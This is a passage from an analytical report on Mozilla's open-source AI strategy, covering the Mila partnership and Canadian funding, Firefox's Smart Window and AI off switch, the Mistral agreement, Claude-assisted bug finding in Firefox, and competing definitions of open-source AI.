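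The leading companies also want their models to work in these languages. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation joined a Gates Foundation coalition of 60 organisations that hopes to reach more than 3 billion people within five years by making AI work in more languages. Lewis-Jong told Gillin that the Collective doesn't necessarily aim to compete with the large data brokers and sees itself as a bridge between developers and neglected communities. If Anthropic trains on data from the Collective, Claude will get better at African languages, which would benefit their speakers and bring Anthropic customers.

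Some data owners already want free use of the resulting model in return for their data, Lewis-Jong told Cullen. A community that wants less dependence as well as better service could go further and ask for the model's weights instead of money. OpenAI would never hand over the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra for a few hours of speech, but it might share those of a small speech recognition model, since it published the weights of one, Whisper, in 2022.

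## The open AI package built with Mila and backed by Canada

An organisation that has a model's weights still needs other software before its staff can use the model. Mozilla has been working on this software since March 2026 with Mila, a non-profit research institute in Montréal founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They want to produce a package that an office with no AI engineers could install on its own machines. In September the Canadian government announced that it would support the work.

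### From portable memory to a complete package

Mila (2026) announced the partnership on 26 March and described it as Mozilla's first with a major AI research lab. According to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*, Mozilla put C$1 million into the first project, a portable memory for AI agents. Mila and Mozilla want to store what an agent learns about its user outside the model, so that users can take that information with them.

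That would address a kind of lock-in that a gateway such as Otari cannot remove. But the tool can only transfer what it has stored itself. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years would still have to get their old record from OpenAI.

In April, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Mozilla's open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech* that the partners would spend the coming months working out which parts of an open stack already existed and which were missing. Surman wanted open AI to be as easy to use as ChatGPT and Claude "in the next year or two", so by April 2028 at the latest.

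On 17 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, Mozilla announced C$5 million for a larger initiative. Hypertec, a Montréal supplier of computing hardware, added C$1 million to speed up the first Canadian installations on its own machines. Mozilla has provided most of the known money and contributes expertise, but Mila leads the technical work. That fits Krikorian's statement that Mozilla doesn't want to own the movement.

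Mila is a strong research institute, but this project requires making a dependable product, which is a different skill from publishing papers. Hemmadi cites an analysis in which Mila had 0.67 percent of the top papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Google had 2.82 percent. Anthropic had only 0.2 percent, which shows that a company can make a dependable product without publishing many top papers.

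The government's support includes money, but Ottawa had not settled the amount. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said at the conference that it was "in the tens of millions" and declined to give the final number. Mila's head, Valérie Pisano, confirmed that the institute was negotiating the funding (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*). The money is for Mila's new role of advancing open source AI on the government's behalf, which may cover more than the package. It would apparently add to the more than C$200 million that Ottawa had committed in June to Mila, its two sister institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

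McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* that the two organisations expect to publish working technical standards within six months, which would be by about mid-March 2027. McLauchlan mentions no deadline for the installable version, which matters more to a small organisation than a standard does. In late November, Mila's news page had nothing newer about the project, but this isn't worrying yet because less than half of the six months had passed.

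### Interface contracts

The first half of the initiative is an open standard, which the partners will publish as "interface contracts". Each contract is a precise technical specification of what one component must accept from the others and what it must return. A test program can check whether a component meets the specification.

A contract for document search, for example, might require the component to accept a question, the identity of the person asking and a maximum number of results. The component would have to return passages with their sources and leave out any file the person isn't allowed to open. If a company's search program became too expensive, the company could replace it with another that met the same contract, without changing the rest of the system.

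A common interface also saves developers a lot of work. If every pair of products needs its own connection, making five models work with eight tools takes 5 × 8 = 40 connections. If all of them follow one standard, each product needs only one, for a total of 5 + 8 = 13.

The contracts can guarantee the form of an answer but not its quality. Replacing some components also means redoing old work. For example, document search usually depends on a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and numbers from different models aren't comparable. A company that changes this model has to process all its documents again, even if both models meet the contract.

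Mila and Mozilla can't force anyone to follow their standard. Developers already use OpenAI's request format and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for some of these connections, so Mila and Mozilla would be sensible to adopt both and write new contracts only for what those leave out, such as memory and access rights. Mozilla.ai's retreat from any-agent, its common interface for agent frameworks, suggests that such a standard needs constant upkeep as the products behind it change.

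### What a small manufacturer would install

The other half is a reference implementation, a working version of the standard that any organisation can install. Mozilla justifies it by citing the production gap in its survey. It gives the example of a small manufacturer whose employees use a private assistant to search manuals and old project files, draft reports and write code.

Suppose the manufacturer makes pumps, and a technician wants to know how tightly to fasten the bolts on a model from 2014. An assistant of this kind usually works as follows:

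1. When the company installs the system, an indexing program divides its manuals and project files into passages and stores them, with their lists of numbers, on the company's server.
2. The technician types the question into a page on the company's network, and the system checks who is asking.
3. The search component finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and leaves out files that the technician has no right to see.
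4. An open-weight model on the same server reads the question and the passages and writes an answer that refers to the right page of the manual.
5. The system records who asked and which files it used.

The documents, questions, answers and records stay on the company's premises, but the model's weights, the software updates and the hardware come from outside. Mozilla also lets organisations install the package on other machines they choose, and a manufacturer that uses a rented server has to trust the hosting company with its files.

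The model has to fit the hardware. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight and runs on one good graphics card. It should be able to find a bolt setting in a manual. It will be much less useful to the company's programmers, because the best model for a single chip was 23 points behind the leader in Mozilla's comparison. The manufacturer might reasonably keep the assistant in-house and continue to pay Anthropic for help with code.

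Mozilla also promises lower costs, since a company using the package no longer pays for each request. For a small firm, the savings depend mostly on how much staff time the system takes. Suppose a firm would otherwise buy chatbot subscriptions for 40 employees at C$40 each a month, or C$19,200 a year. A C$20,000 server that lasts four years costs C$5,000 a year, which leaves C$14,200 for staff time. If a technician earns C$80,000 a year, the firm saves money only if the system takes less than about 18% of the technician's time.

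Subscriptions: 40 × C$40 × 12 = C$19,200 a year

Own server, with one day of upkeep a week: C$5,000 + C$16,000 = C$21,000 a year

Own server, with one day of upkeep a month: C$5,000 + C$4,000 = C$9,000 a year

These prices are only illustrative and leave out electricity, but they suggest that the package has to take over most of the work of keeping the system running. The open model is free in all these cases, but the company saves money only if someone else has already done that work.

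### Surman's case for the middle powers

Mila and Mozilla also hope the partnership will lead to cooperation among middle powers, states with some economic weight but no AI company as large as OpenAI. Surman argued in Fortune in June that these countries depend on technology that a foreign government can switch off. With open source AI, they could own what they use and inspect how it works. None would have to build everything alone, because each could use what the others had paid for. Surman took the idea of a middle-power alliance from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who called for one at the World Economic Forum in January.

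Surman's main example is the suspension of access to Anthropic's Mythos, which happened largely as he describes. *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026) appeared in Digital Journal on 16 June alongside a headline about Anthropic cutting access to AI "models" because of a US national security order. Anthropic therefore acted on the government's orders, and Mythos was apparently not the only model affected. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, published in November, Tony Oweke calls the suspension a "kill-switch" moment and names it, along with the trade war with the United States, as a reason Canada is concerned about dependence.

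The package would have protected its users from only part of the damage. The pump manufacturer's assistant would have kept answering questions, but a security team that used Mythos to find flaws in software would have had to use a much weaker model, since open-weight models are six to seven months behind in that field.

Surman is less exact about the governments' plans. He writes that the European Union joined Canada, but PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) puts the European plan one day before the Canadian one. Mila welcomed the Canadian plan on 4 June in *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). The suspension probably prompted neither plan, because both were public well before Digital Journal's headline.

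He is right that Canada made open source a priority. In its strategy, AI for All, the government promised to lead an international effort to fund open source AI in the public interest. But the official text from the country's industry department (ISED), *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, has six pillars, and none has open source in its title. One is about "Scaling Canadian Champions", a different way to become independent that has so far been much better funded.

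The Logic reported that the European package includes a strategy to support open source start-ups. According to Surman, the EU was also developing guidelines that would favour open source when governments buy software. If adopted, these could have the largest effect of the plans he mentions, because they would redirect money that governments already spend. He also cites a new Open Source Builder's Fund in Britain but doesn't give its size.

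Sharing the cost is the most attractive part of Surman's argument, but a coalition could fail over who pays. Suppose the package costs C$10 million a year to maintain and is worth C$4 million a year to each of five countries. Together they gain C$20 million a year, twice the cost. But no country would pay for it alone, and each would do best if the other four paid, because it could download the software anyway. Linux has largely avoided this problem because companies that earn money from it pay programmers to improve it. Hypertec has a similar reason to contribute, since the package could help it sell servers.

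Research institutes show some signs of cooperating. Mila announced a partnership with the German research centre DFKI two days before the launch with Mozilla, and one with the French institute Inria on 8 October. The package appears in neither headline, and no other government has publicly joined Canada in supporting it. Mozilla said in September that it was looking for more partners.

### How independent its users would be

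*The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) uses a Canadian government note to divide sovereignty into three kinds. Technological sovereignty is the freedom to choose technology without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers. Operational sovereignty means that foreigners can't interfere with how a service runs. Data sovereignty means that information stays under the country's own laws and control.

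A local installation helps most with protecting data. Under the US CLOUD Act, a court can order a company with strong enough links to the United States to hand over records that it holds or controls. Geist points out that the law can apply to Canadian-owned companies with American operations. If the pump manufacturer keeps its files on its own server, Mozilla and Hypertec have nothing to hand over. The manufacturer could still receive an order if it does enough business in the United States.

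It also does well on operations, because no supplier has to give permission for the system to run each day. The technology remains largely foreign, and how much that matters depends on what the company would have left if a supplier stopped:

| What the company needs | Where it mostly comes from | What remains if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | American designers such as Nvidia | The chips it has, until they wear out or become too slow |
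| Model weights | Chinese labs, for the best open models | The current version |
| Package software | Mila, Mozilla and other open source developers | The current version, without security fixes |
| Documents and records | The company itself | Everything |

If a supplier stopped supplying it, the company would lose a closed model that day, but with the package it would have time to find a replacement, probably years for the chips and months for the software. That extra time is a real gain, though it falls short of what most people would call independence.

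Canadian companies already accept Chinese models. In August the information company Thomson Reuters released an internal model built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba, as McLauchlan reported. Interface contracts would be most useful here, because they would let a company that lost access to new Chinese models switch to one from Cohere, Canada's largest developer of language models, or from France's Mistral.

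Chips are harder to replace. Hypertec supplies servers but doesn't design the AI chips in them, and much of the software for running models works best on Nvidia's chips. Geist considers Canada's reliance on foreign chips, software and models "largely unavoidable". Oweke notes that computing power under Canadian control is harder for foreigners to restrict but will probably be smaller in scale and cost more than what American companies rent out. The Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing, while Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta.

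At a conference in September, speakers from Microsoft and Cohere argued that Canada should choose which parts of AI it needs to control and not try to build everything at home (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). Microsoft benefits if Canada keeps buying abroad, but the advice is reasonable, because a hospital has more to fear from losing control of its patients' records than from using an American chip to process them.

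Ottawa has begun to make such choices when it gives out money. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, describes new rules for a C$1 billion fund that helps companies pay for computing. The fund covers up to 80 percent of the cost if the provider is Canadian-owned, makes its decisions in Canada and keeps the data there. For a Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company, the limit is 50 percent. A customer therefore pays 20 percent of one bill or 50 percent of the other, and since

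0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

a Canadian provider can charge two and a half times as much and still cost the customer no more. In the fund's first phase both kinds of provider received the same 67 percent. A subsidy this large can change what companies buy even if the Canadian service is no better. But it pays for computing from cloud providers, so a manufacturer that bought its own server, as Mozilla recommends, would apparently get nothing.

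### C$6 million for the package and C$1.6 billion for Cohere

The sums involved differ enormously:

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, for the memory project | C$1 million | Committed in March 2026 |
| Mozilla, for the package | C$5 million | Committed in September |
| Hypertec, for first installations | C$1 million | Committed for the first year |
| Ottawa, for Mila's open source work | "Tens of millions" | Under negotiation in September |
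| Ottawa, for a stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Announced in October, payable in stages |

If an experienced engineer costs C$200,000 a year including overheads, Mozilla's C$5 million pays for ten engineers for two and a half years. That is probably enough for a first version, because most of the components already exist and the team mainly has to make them work together. But Mozilla.ai had US$30 million for a similar task and was still looking for a market after three years.

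The money is less adequate for maintenance, which involves fixing security flaws in every component, testing new models every few months and helping charities whose systems stop working. A permanent team of ten would cost C$2 million a year for as long as anyone relies on the package. If Ottawa's "tens of millions" means at least C$20 million and all of it goes to the package, it would fund that team for at least ten years. The federal negotiations therefore matter more to the project's future than anything Mozilla has promised.

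The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out a federal investment more than 260 times as large as the C$6 million from Mozilla and Hypertec. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ottawa gets shares it may be able to sell at a profit, and because training models costs far more than packaging them. Ottawa's stake in Cohere could still cost four fifths as much as the C$2 billion it has committed to computing. Cohere is meant to make Canada more independent in AI, but its other investors include Nvidia, its American chip supplier.

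The two projects could help each other. Cohere has released powerful models openly, according to McLauchlan. It mainly sells to large companies in regulated industries, while Mila and Mozilla want to serve small businesses and charities. If the package used one of Cohere's open models by default, it would no longer need a Chinese model, at least for ordinary tasks. But Cohere might keep its next model closed if free copies began to reduce its sales.

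Ottawa could have protected itself against that. McIntyre put Cohere's value at C$35.7 billion, so Ottawa's C$1.6 billion would buy less than 5 percent of the company, about the share Mozilla Ventures holds in a typical start-up. The government made up for the small stake by attaching five commitments to the investment. Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing there, keep its headquarters in the country, support Canadian research and work with the AI Safety Institute. None of these commitments requires Cohere to keep publishing its models' weights.

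## AI in Firefox and the partnership with Mistral

Mozilla controls which AI services people see in Firefox, though not which models Cohere publishes or what a manufacturer installs. Firefox is its only product with a mass audience, so it is Mozilla's best chance of bringing open models to people who would never install one themselves. In January Mozilla promised an optional AI Window for Firefox and a way to turn all AI off. It released the off switch within a month. The AI Window, now called Smart Window, was still in public beta on 24 September, according to Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026).

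Mozilla has given two figures for Firefox's monthly users, 145 million and about 200 million, but defined neither, so the size of the audience is unclear. The lower figure may exclude phones, in which case about 55 million people use Firefox on phones, but this is a guess. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of a joint project, says that hundreds of millions of people rely on Firefox every day. That is very unlikely to be right if Mozilla counts about 200 million users a month.

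Smart Window can reach only some of these people. It works only on desktop computers, according to Mozilla's *Built for getting stuff done*, requires a Mozilla account, and by late September was available only in the United States, Canada and France. Mozilla does not appear to have published how many people use it.

### The off switch

The AI controls came with Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that users can turn on or off separately: translation, image descriptions in PDFs, tab group suggestions, link previews, and a sidebar chatbot. A switch labelled "Block AI enhancements" turns off all of them and any that Mozilla adds later, and stops pop-ups that advertise them. The settings persist through updates.

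These features differ greatly in how much they make users depend on AI companies. Translation and image descriptions use small models that Firefox downloads to the user's computer, and the text and images stay there, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*. The sidebar instead opens the services of companies such as OpenAI. Someone who uses the main switch to avoid OpenAI also turns off translation, which doesn't rely on OpenAI, though they can turn it back on separately.

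The controls cover fewer features on phones. eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* lists controls for translation, voice search and page summaries on Android, but only for translation and summaries on iPhones. Recent iPhones generate the summaries with Apple's AI. Other supported devices send the page to servers where Mozilla runs a Mistral Small model.

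Mozilla kept this promise quickly and completely, at least on desktops. But the switch only lets people avoid the AI features built into the browser, and doesn't affect sites like ChatGPT that they open in a tab.

### What Smart Window reads and remembers

Smart Window is a separate kind of browser window with an assistant beside the page. The assistant can summarise pages, compare information from several tabs, find a page the user saw last week, and organise or close tabs. When OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried it in March, the assistant couldn't fill in forms, click on things or shop, so it could do much less than the agent Krikorian imagines, which would negotiate on its user's behalf.

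Suppose someone asks which of the tents they looked at last week was the lightest. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes roughly these steps:

1. A small model on the user's computer decides whether the request is a question for the assistant or an ordinary web search.
2. For a question, Smart Window looks through the titles and addresses of pages in the browsing history. It opens the relevant ones in the background and copies useful parts into the prompt, along with anything it remembers about the user that seems to matter.
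3. It sends the whole prompt to a Mozilla server.
4. The server forwards the prompt to an outside model, whose operator sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's.
5. If the model lacks the information, Mozilla consults a search partner. Since August that has been Exa, and Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* adds that the assistant can then show its sources.
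6. The user sees the answer and a list of the memories that went into it, and can ask again without them.

Hiding the user's address gives only limited protection, because a prompt that contains parts of their browsing history may still reveal who they are. Mozilla says it doesn't keep chat logs without permission or train models on the chats, and that the model providers don't store the chats either.

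The memories are short statements, such as "Researches local hiking trails", which Smart Window infers from browsing and chats. Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* says the first set can draw on up to 60 days of history or 3,000 items, whichever comes first. Smart Window may then update the memories after 30 new pages or 10 new messages. It never uses private windows, and filters are supposed to keep out sensitive subjects such as health and money.

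Deleting the browsing history doesn't delete the memories. Turning off learning doesn't either, and the assistant keeps using existing memories until the user removes them or they expire. Mozilla writes that the data is "not accessible to Mozilla", but its servers have to process the history to produce the memories. It would be more accurate to say that Mozilla doesn't keep the data.

The design does avoid one kind of lock-in. Firefox stores the memories on the user's computer rather than with the model's owner, so a user who changes from Google's model to Mistral's can keep them. But Firefox can't yet sync them to a second computer or transfer them to a competitor's assistant. The portable memory that Mozilla is paying Mila to develop would have to do both.

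### The models and what they cost

Smart Window began with three models, which Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* describes by their strengths. Mistral's replaced one of them in September.

| Label in Smart Window | Model | Maker | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | Closed |
| Flexible | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Open-weight |
| Personalized, until September | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open-weight |
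| Personalized, since September | Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | Open-weight |

The selection of models in Smart Window suits Mozilla's cause better than the one in Octonous, whose built-in models all came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Even the OpenAI model in Smart Window was open-weight. The only closed model comes from Google, which already supplies most of Mozilla's search income.

But the labels describe speed and style, not openness. Someone who chooses "Fast" for quick answers gets the closed model, perhaps without realising that the choice involved openness.

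Google must run Gemini itself or control who does. For the open-weight models, neither the privacy notice nor the guide to the models names the company whose computers run them. Users can also connect their own model. Their prompts then bypass Mozilla's servers, but Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected. Only this option comes close to what Krikorian means by ownership. Mozilla can remove any of the other models at any time, as it did with OpenAI's.

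Smart Window is free, but Mozilla limits how much each person can use it in a day, partly because of what the models cost to run. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a regular user asks 3,600 questions a year, about ten a day, and each involves 5,000 tokens of input and a 300-token answer. At the prices CloudSigma charges for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, a year of this costs

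18 million × $0.15 / million + 1.08 million × $0.60 / million ≈ $3.35

Firefox-related income was $658.5 million in 2024. That is $3.29 per user if Firefox has 200 million users, or $4.54 if it has 145 million. A regular user of the assistant could therefore cost about as much as Firefox earns from an average user. Ten million regular users would cost about $33 million a year, a quarter of Mozilla's AI budget for 2026. Mozilla may pay less than these prices, and users in rich countries probably bring in more than the average. But some questions to the assistant will replace web searches that would have earned Mozilla money.

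This gives Mozilla a strong reason to prefer efficient models. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion weights, but much of the model is divided into 128 "experts", and only four of them process each token. Each token therefore uses about 6 billion weights, or 5 percent, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. The computer still has to hold all the weights in memory, and at half a byte each they take up about 60 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop.

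### The agreement of 16 September

Mozilla and Mistral announced their partnership on 16 September 2026. Mistral Small 4 became available in Smart Window in the United States and Canada, and the beta opened in France, the first new market with official support for French. Mozilla planned to enter more European countries later in the year. *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Mistral had named Britain and Germany as the next two.

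Mozilla says it chose the model after testing it in Smart Window, including in several languages. Its engineers generally test models on browsing tasks, such as summarising a page or comparing products, and check how they handle harmful content and what they cost to run. Mozilla published no scores with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral's model did better than the one it replaced or was chosen because it was good enough and European.

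In *Mozilla and Mistral*, Downes (2026) described trying the assistant on the day of the announcement. Downes first asked who had written the page on the screen, and the assistant got it wrong. One question is weak evidence, and Downes didn't say which model had answered, but reading the current page is the most basic thing such an assistant has to do.

The companies did not disclose financial terms. If Mistral pays for its place in Firefox, Mozilla gains a small source of income similar to its search deals. If Mozilla pays Mistral, the agreement adds to the cost of running Smart Window. Because Mistral publishes the model's weights, Mozilla could probably have used it without a partnership, so the agreement may be mainly about publicity and technical help.

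Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who runs Mozilla Corporation, said that people shouldn't be "chained to one company's self-serving pipeline". Mozilla fears that a few companies will control the browser, the search engine and the AI model together. It argues that Firefox lets Mistral reach people without owning a browser, which is the best argument for the agreement. Mistral, a European company, has nothing like the search page and phones that helped Google spread Chrome. If Google and Microsoft favour their own models in their browsers, an independent browser could become one of the few places where a smaller company can compete.

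So far, the agreement has done little to move users from closed models to open ones, because Mistral Small 4 replaced another open-weight model and Gemini stayed. OpenAI lost its place but probably earned nothing from it. Users could choose from two other models or connect their own, although Mozilla had advertised a "multitude". The agreement matters more in France, where people got an assistant they didn't have before and could choose a French model in it. Mozilla could go further by also offering an open-weight model as the "Fast" choice.

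### Objections from users

Many Firefox users didn't want an AI assistant from any company. In December 2025 Mozilla announced that Firefox would become an "AI browser", and a former Mozilla employee described a wide backlash on hidde.blog. The writer was already using an AI-free version of Firefox made by other developers, but found Mozilla's AI features fairly sensible. Much of the anger seems to have been about the direction the announcement implied.

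Enzor-DeMeo, then new in the job, promised an AI "kill switch" the same month, according to Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch*. When Mozilla presented the controls on 2 February, PPC Land described them as a response to growing demands from users.

In March, OMG! Ubuntu made a more specific complaint. It found that Smart Window's memories included searches and visits from months before its reviewer had turned the feature on, and called this the creepiest part of the product. Mozilla admitted a mistake and promised to explain the feature better when people first use it. It seems to have kept the practice, since its later guide still allows memories based on up to 60 days of earlier history. Asking users clearly at the start may be enough for most people, but starting with an empty memory would be a safer default.

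By May the reaction was more mixed. It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little* found the assistant more capable than expected. The reviewer was less happy with how quickly Mozilla kept adding AI features and wondered "where it all ends". An off switch doesn't resolve that worry, because people who turn AI off may still think Mozilla's engineers should be working on something else.

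On 25 October Mozilla began a campaign called "Come Back to Firefox", which Marketing-Interactive's *Firefox brings back meme royalty for an internet throwback* describes as an attempt to win back former users. It includes internet celebrities from earlier years. One of them, Annoying Orange, makes fun of AI features that keep asking for attention, according to Tech Times UK's *What Happened to the Internet?* (2026). John Solomon, Mozilla's marketing chief, said the challenge was to use nostalgia without being "stuck in the past".

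The campaign's website, Mozilla's *Come back to Firefox*, now advertises the AI off switch, which began as a concession to critics. Its comparison with other browsers lists a "One-click AI off switch" among Firefox's advantages and rates what Chrome and Edge offer as "Limited".

Advertising an off switch while developing an assistant is consistent with a promise of choice, but it is an awkward strategy because the campaign and the Mistral agreement depend on different people. If the users who return are mostly those who dislike AI, Firefox will grow and earn more from search, but Mistral won't gain much of an audience.

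### Claude in the sidebar and in the search for bugs

Firefox users who want AI can choose chatbots from the companies Mozilla opposes. In September the sidebar offered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, but not Microsoft's Copilot, which had been on the February list. Mozilla argues that offering several chatbots is better than building in just one, as some browsers do, and that users can keep the service they already trust or pay for.

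Including ChatGPT in the Firefox sidebar fits Mozilla's promise of choice. Leaving it out would annoy people who use it without hurting OpenAI, which hardly needs Firefox. But the sidebar doesn't reduce dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, because someone who switches from Claude to ChatGPT still uses a closed model, and their past conversations stay with Anthropic.

Mozilla has also worked with Anthropic itself. Anthropic wanted a hard test of whether Claude could find security flaws, and chose Firefox because its code is complex and well tested. It first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce known flaws in old versions. The model did well, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so the researchers then had it look for unreported ones.

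After twenty minutes, Claude found a flaw that could make Firefox use memory it had already released, which might let an attacker put malicious data there. Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Ben Asher and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla then built its own system, which directs a model to one part of the code and has it write a test to trigger the suspected flaw. If the test doesn't trigger the flaw, the system can discard the report. Mozilla ran many copies of the system in parallel, first with Opus 4.6 and later with Claude Mythos Preview.

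| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Release with most of the fixes | Firefox 148, February 2026 | Firefox 150, April 2026 |
| Security flaws found | 22 | 271 |
| Of these, high severity | 14 | 180 |

Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that the 14 serious flaws were almost a fifth of all those Mozilla fixed in 2025. On that basis, the 180 that Mythos found are about two and a half times the 2025 total. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of these bugs, and Mythos found roughly 300, including some that Mozilla fixed in smaller releases.

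An attacker usually has to get through several layers of protection, so a serious flaw doesn't necessarily lead to a usable attack. Anthropic spent about $4,000 trying to get Opus 4.6 to turn its discoveries into attacks. The model succeeded in two cases, both in a test version without some of Firefox's normal defences. Even so, the number of fixes is unusually high, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

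Mozilla's use of Claude doesn't contradict Krikorian's narrower aim, which leaves the most demanding work to the leading labs. The fixes are in Firefox's open-source code, and Anthropic can't take them back. Mozilla also owns the system around the model and says it is "trivial to swap in different models", so it has followed its own advice about avoiding lock-in. Firefox 148, the release that let users block AI, also contained the first fixes found with Claude.

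Mozilla's use of Anthropic's Mythos counts against the broader hope that open AI can match the leading companies, because Mozilla needed the best model available and that model was closed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Anthropic had given only a handful of organisations access. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so Mozilla could probably have repeated the February search with one of them by September. But waiting would have left Firefox users exposed, because attackers could have used those months to look for flaws.

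By choosing which partners could use Mythos first, Anthropic also influenced whose software became safer first, a power that Mozilla's strategy hardly addresses. Mozilla got early access, while most small open source projects had to wait.

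## What counts as open, and whether openness makes AI safer

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, small open source projects could have searched their own code for flaws as early as Mozilla did, but attackers could have searched the same code. Surman, writing for Mozilla in August 2026, called open approaches a possible "foundation for safer, more democratic, more accountable AI". Whether they provide that foundation depends on which parts of an AI system a developer opens and how other people use them.

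### Openness by degrees

Surman was presenting a framework that came out of the Columbia Convening, a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024. More than 40 people from start-ups, non-profit labs, universities and campaign groups discussed what "open" should mean for AI. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. Camille François of Columbia, Surman and others drew on the same work for *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, an article published in Communications of the ACM in 2026.

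"Open source" has a clear meaning for ordinary software. Programmers write and edit source code, so publishing it gives everyone else the same starting point. A model has no exact equivalent of source code. Its weights determine what it does, but no one can read them as a programmer reads code, and the data used to train it may be too large or too private to publish. Basdevant and colleagues know of no simple way to remove a document from a finished model without retraining the whole system.

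Their framework divides a model into data, code and weights, and then subdivides each. The data, for example, includes the text for the main training run, examples for later training, people's judgements of the model's answers, and test questions. Besides the model, an AI system needs chips, software to run on them and a page where users can type. Each part can have its own documentation, licence and safeguards. A developer may release any of this in full, in part, only to approved people, or not at all.

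François and the other authors deliberately set no minimum for what counts as open, because people want openness for different reasons. A company that fears lock-in needs the weights and a licence to use them, while someone studying racial bias in a model also needs the training data. The 2024 paper lists fifteen benefits of openness, and few of them require every part to be open.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo compared

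DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, is open-weight, while OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. Most of the details on R1 come from Serendeep's blog post *The Open Source AI Lie*, and most of the details on OLMo's first release come from Basdevant and colleagues.

| Part | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published, with over 500 versions from different stages of training |
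| Code to run the model | Published | Published |
| Training code | Partly published | Published |
| Training data | Secret | Published |
| Documentation | A paper on the training method | A paper, training logs and the code for its tests |
| Licence | MIT, which allows commercial use | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| Safeguards that a user can't remove | None | None |

Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, would look much like OLMo in this table. In Mozilla's September report, Krikorian praises the Swiss for releasing the weights, data and training code.

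The missing data matters most to people who want to check a model. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to find old flaws in Firefox, they worried that it had already seen the answers in training. An outsider running the same test on R1 would have no way to check this, but could search OLMo's training data for the answers. A company that only wants to avoid dependence on a supplier loses little by choosing R1, and it gets a much stronger model than the early versions of OLMo, which had at most 7 billion weights.

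Even complete openness gives only limited transparency. No one can read all the text in a modern training set, and knowing what a model learned from doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, acknowledges in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that language models develop behaviour in "often unpredictable and inexplicable" ways.

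### Where the Open Source Initiative draws the line

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its definition of open source AI in October 2024. Unlike the framework, it is a pass-or-fail test. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

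Developers don't have to publish all the data, but they must share what they legally can, say where others can find or buy data they can't share themselves, and describe in detail any data that has to stay private. A hospital could therefore train an open source model on patients' records without publishing them, and another hospital could follow the description using its own records.

Some critics want all the data to be public, because otherwise no one can fully reproduce or check a model. OSI replies that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. That is probably right, but OSI's compromise means outsiders have to trust the developer's description of data they can't see.

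When volunteers tried out OSI's AI definition, OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla checked came with the data information OSI asks for. The sixteen presumably didn't include OLMo or Apertus, so the finding shows what well-known developers choose to withhold rather than what it is possible to release. Mozilla also confused the matter slightly by printing under the chart OSI's ten-point definition for software, which doesn't mention training data.

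Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* is mostly about models that aren't open source by OSI's standard, as Mozilla acknowledges in its warning about open weights.

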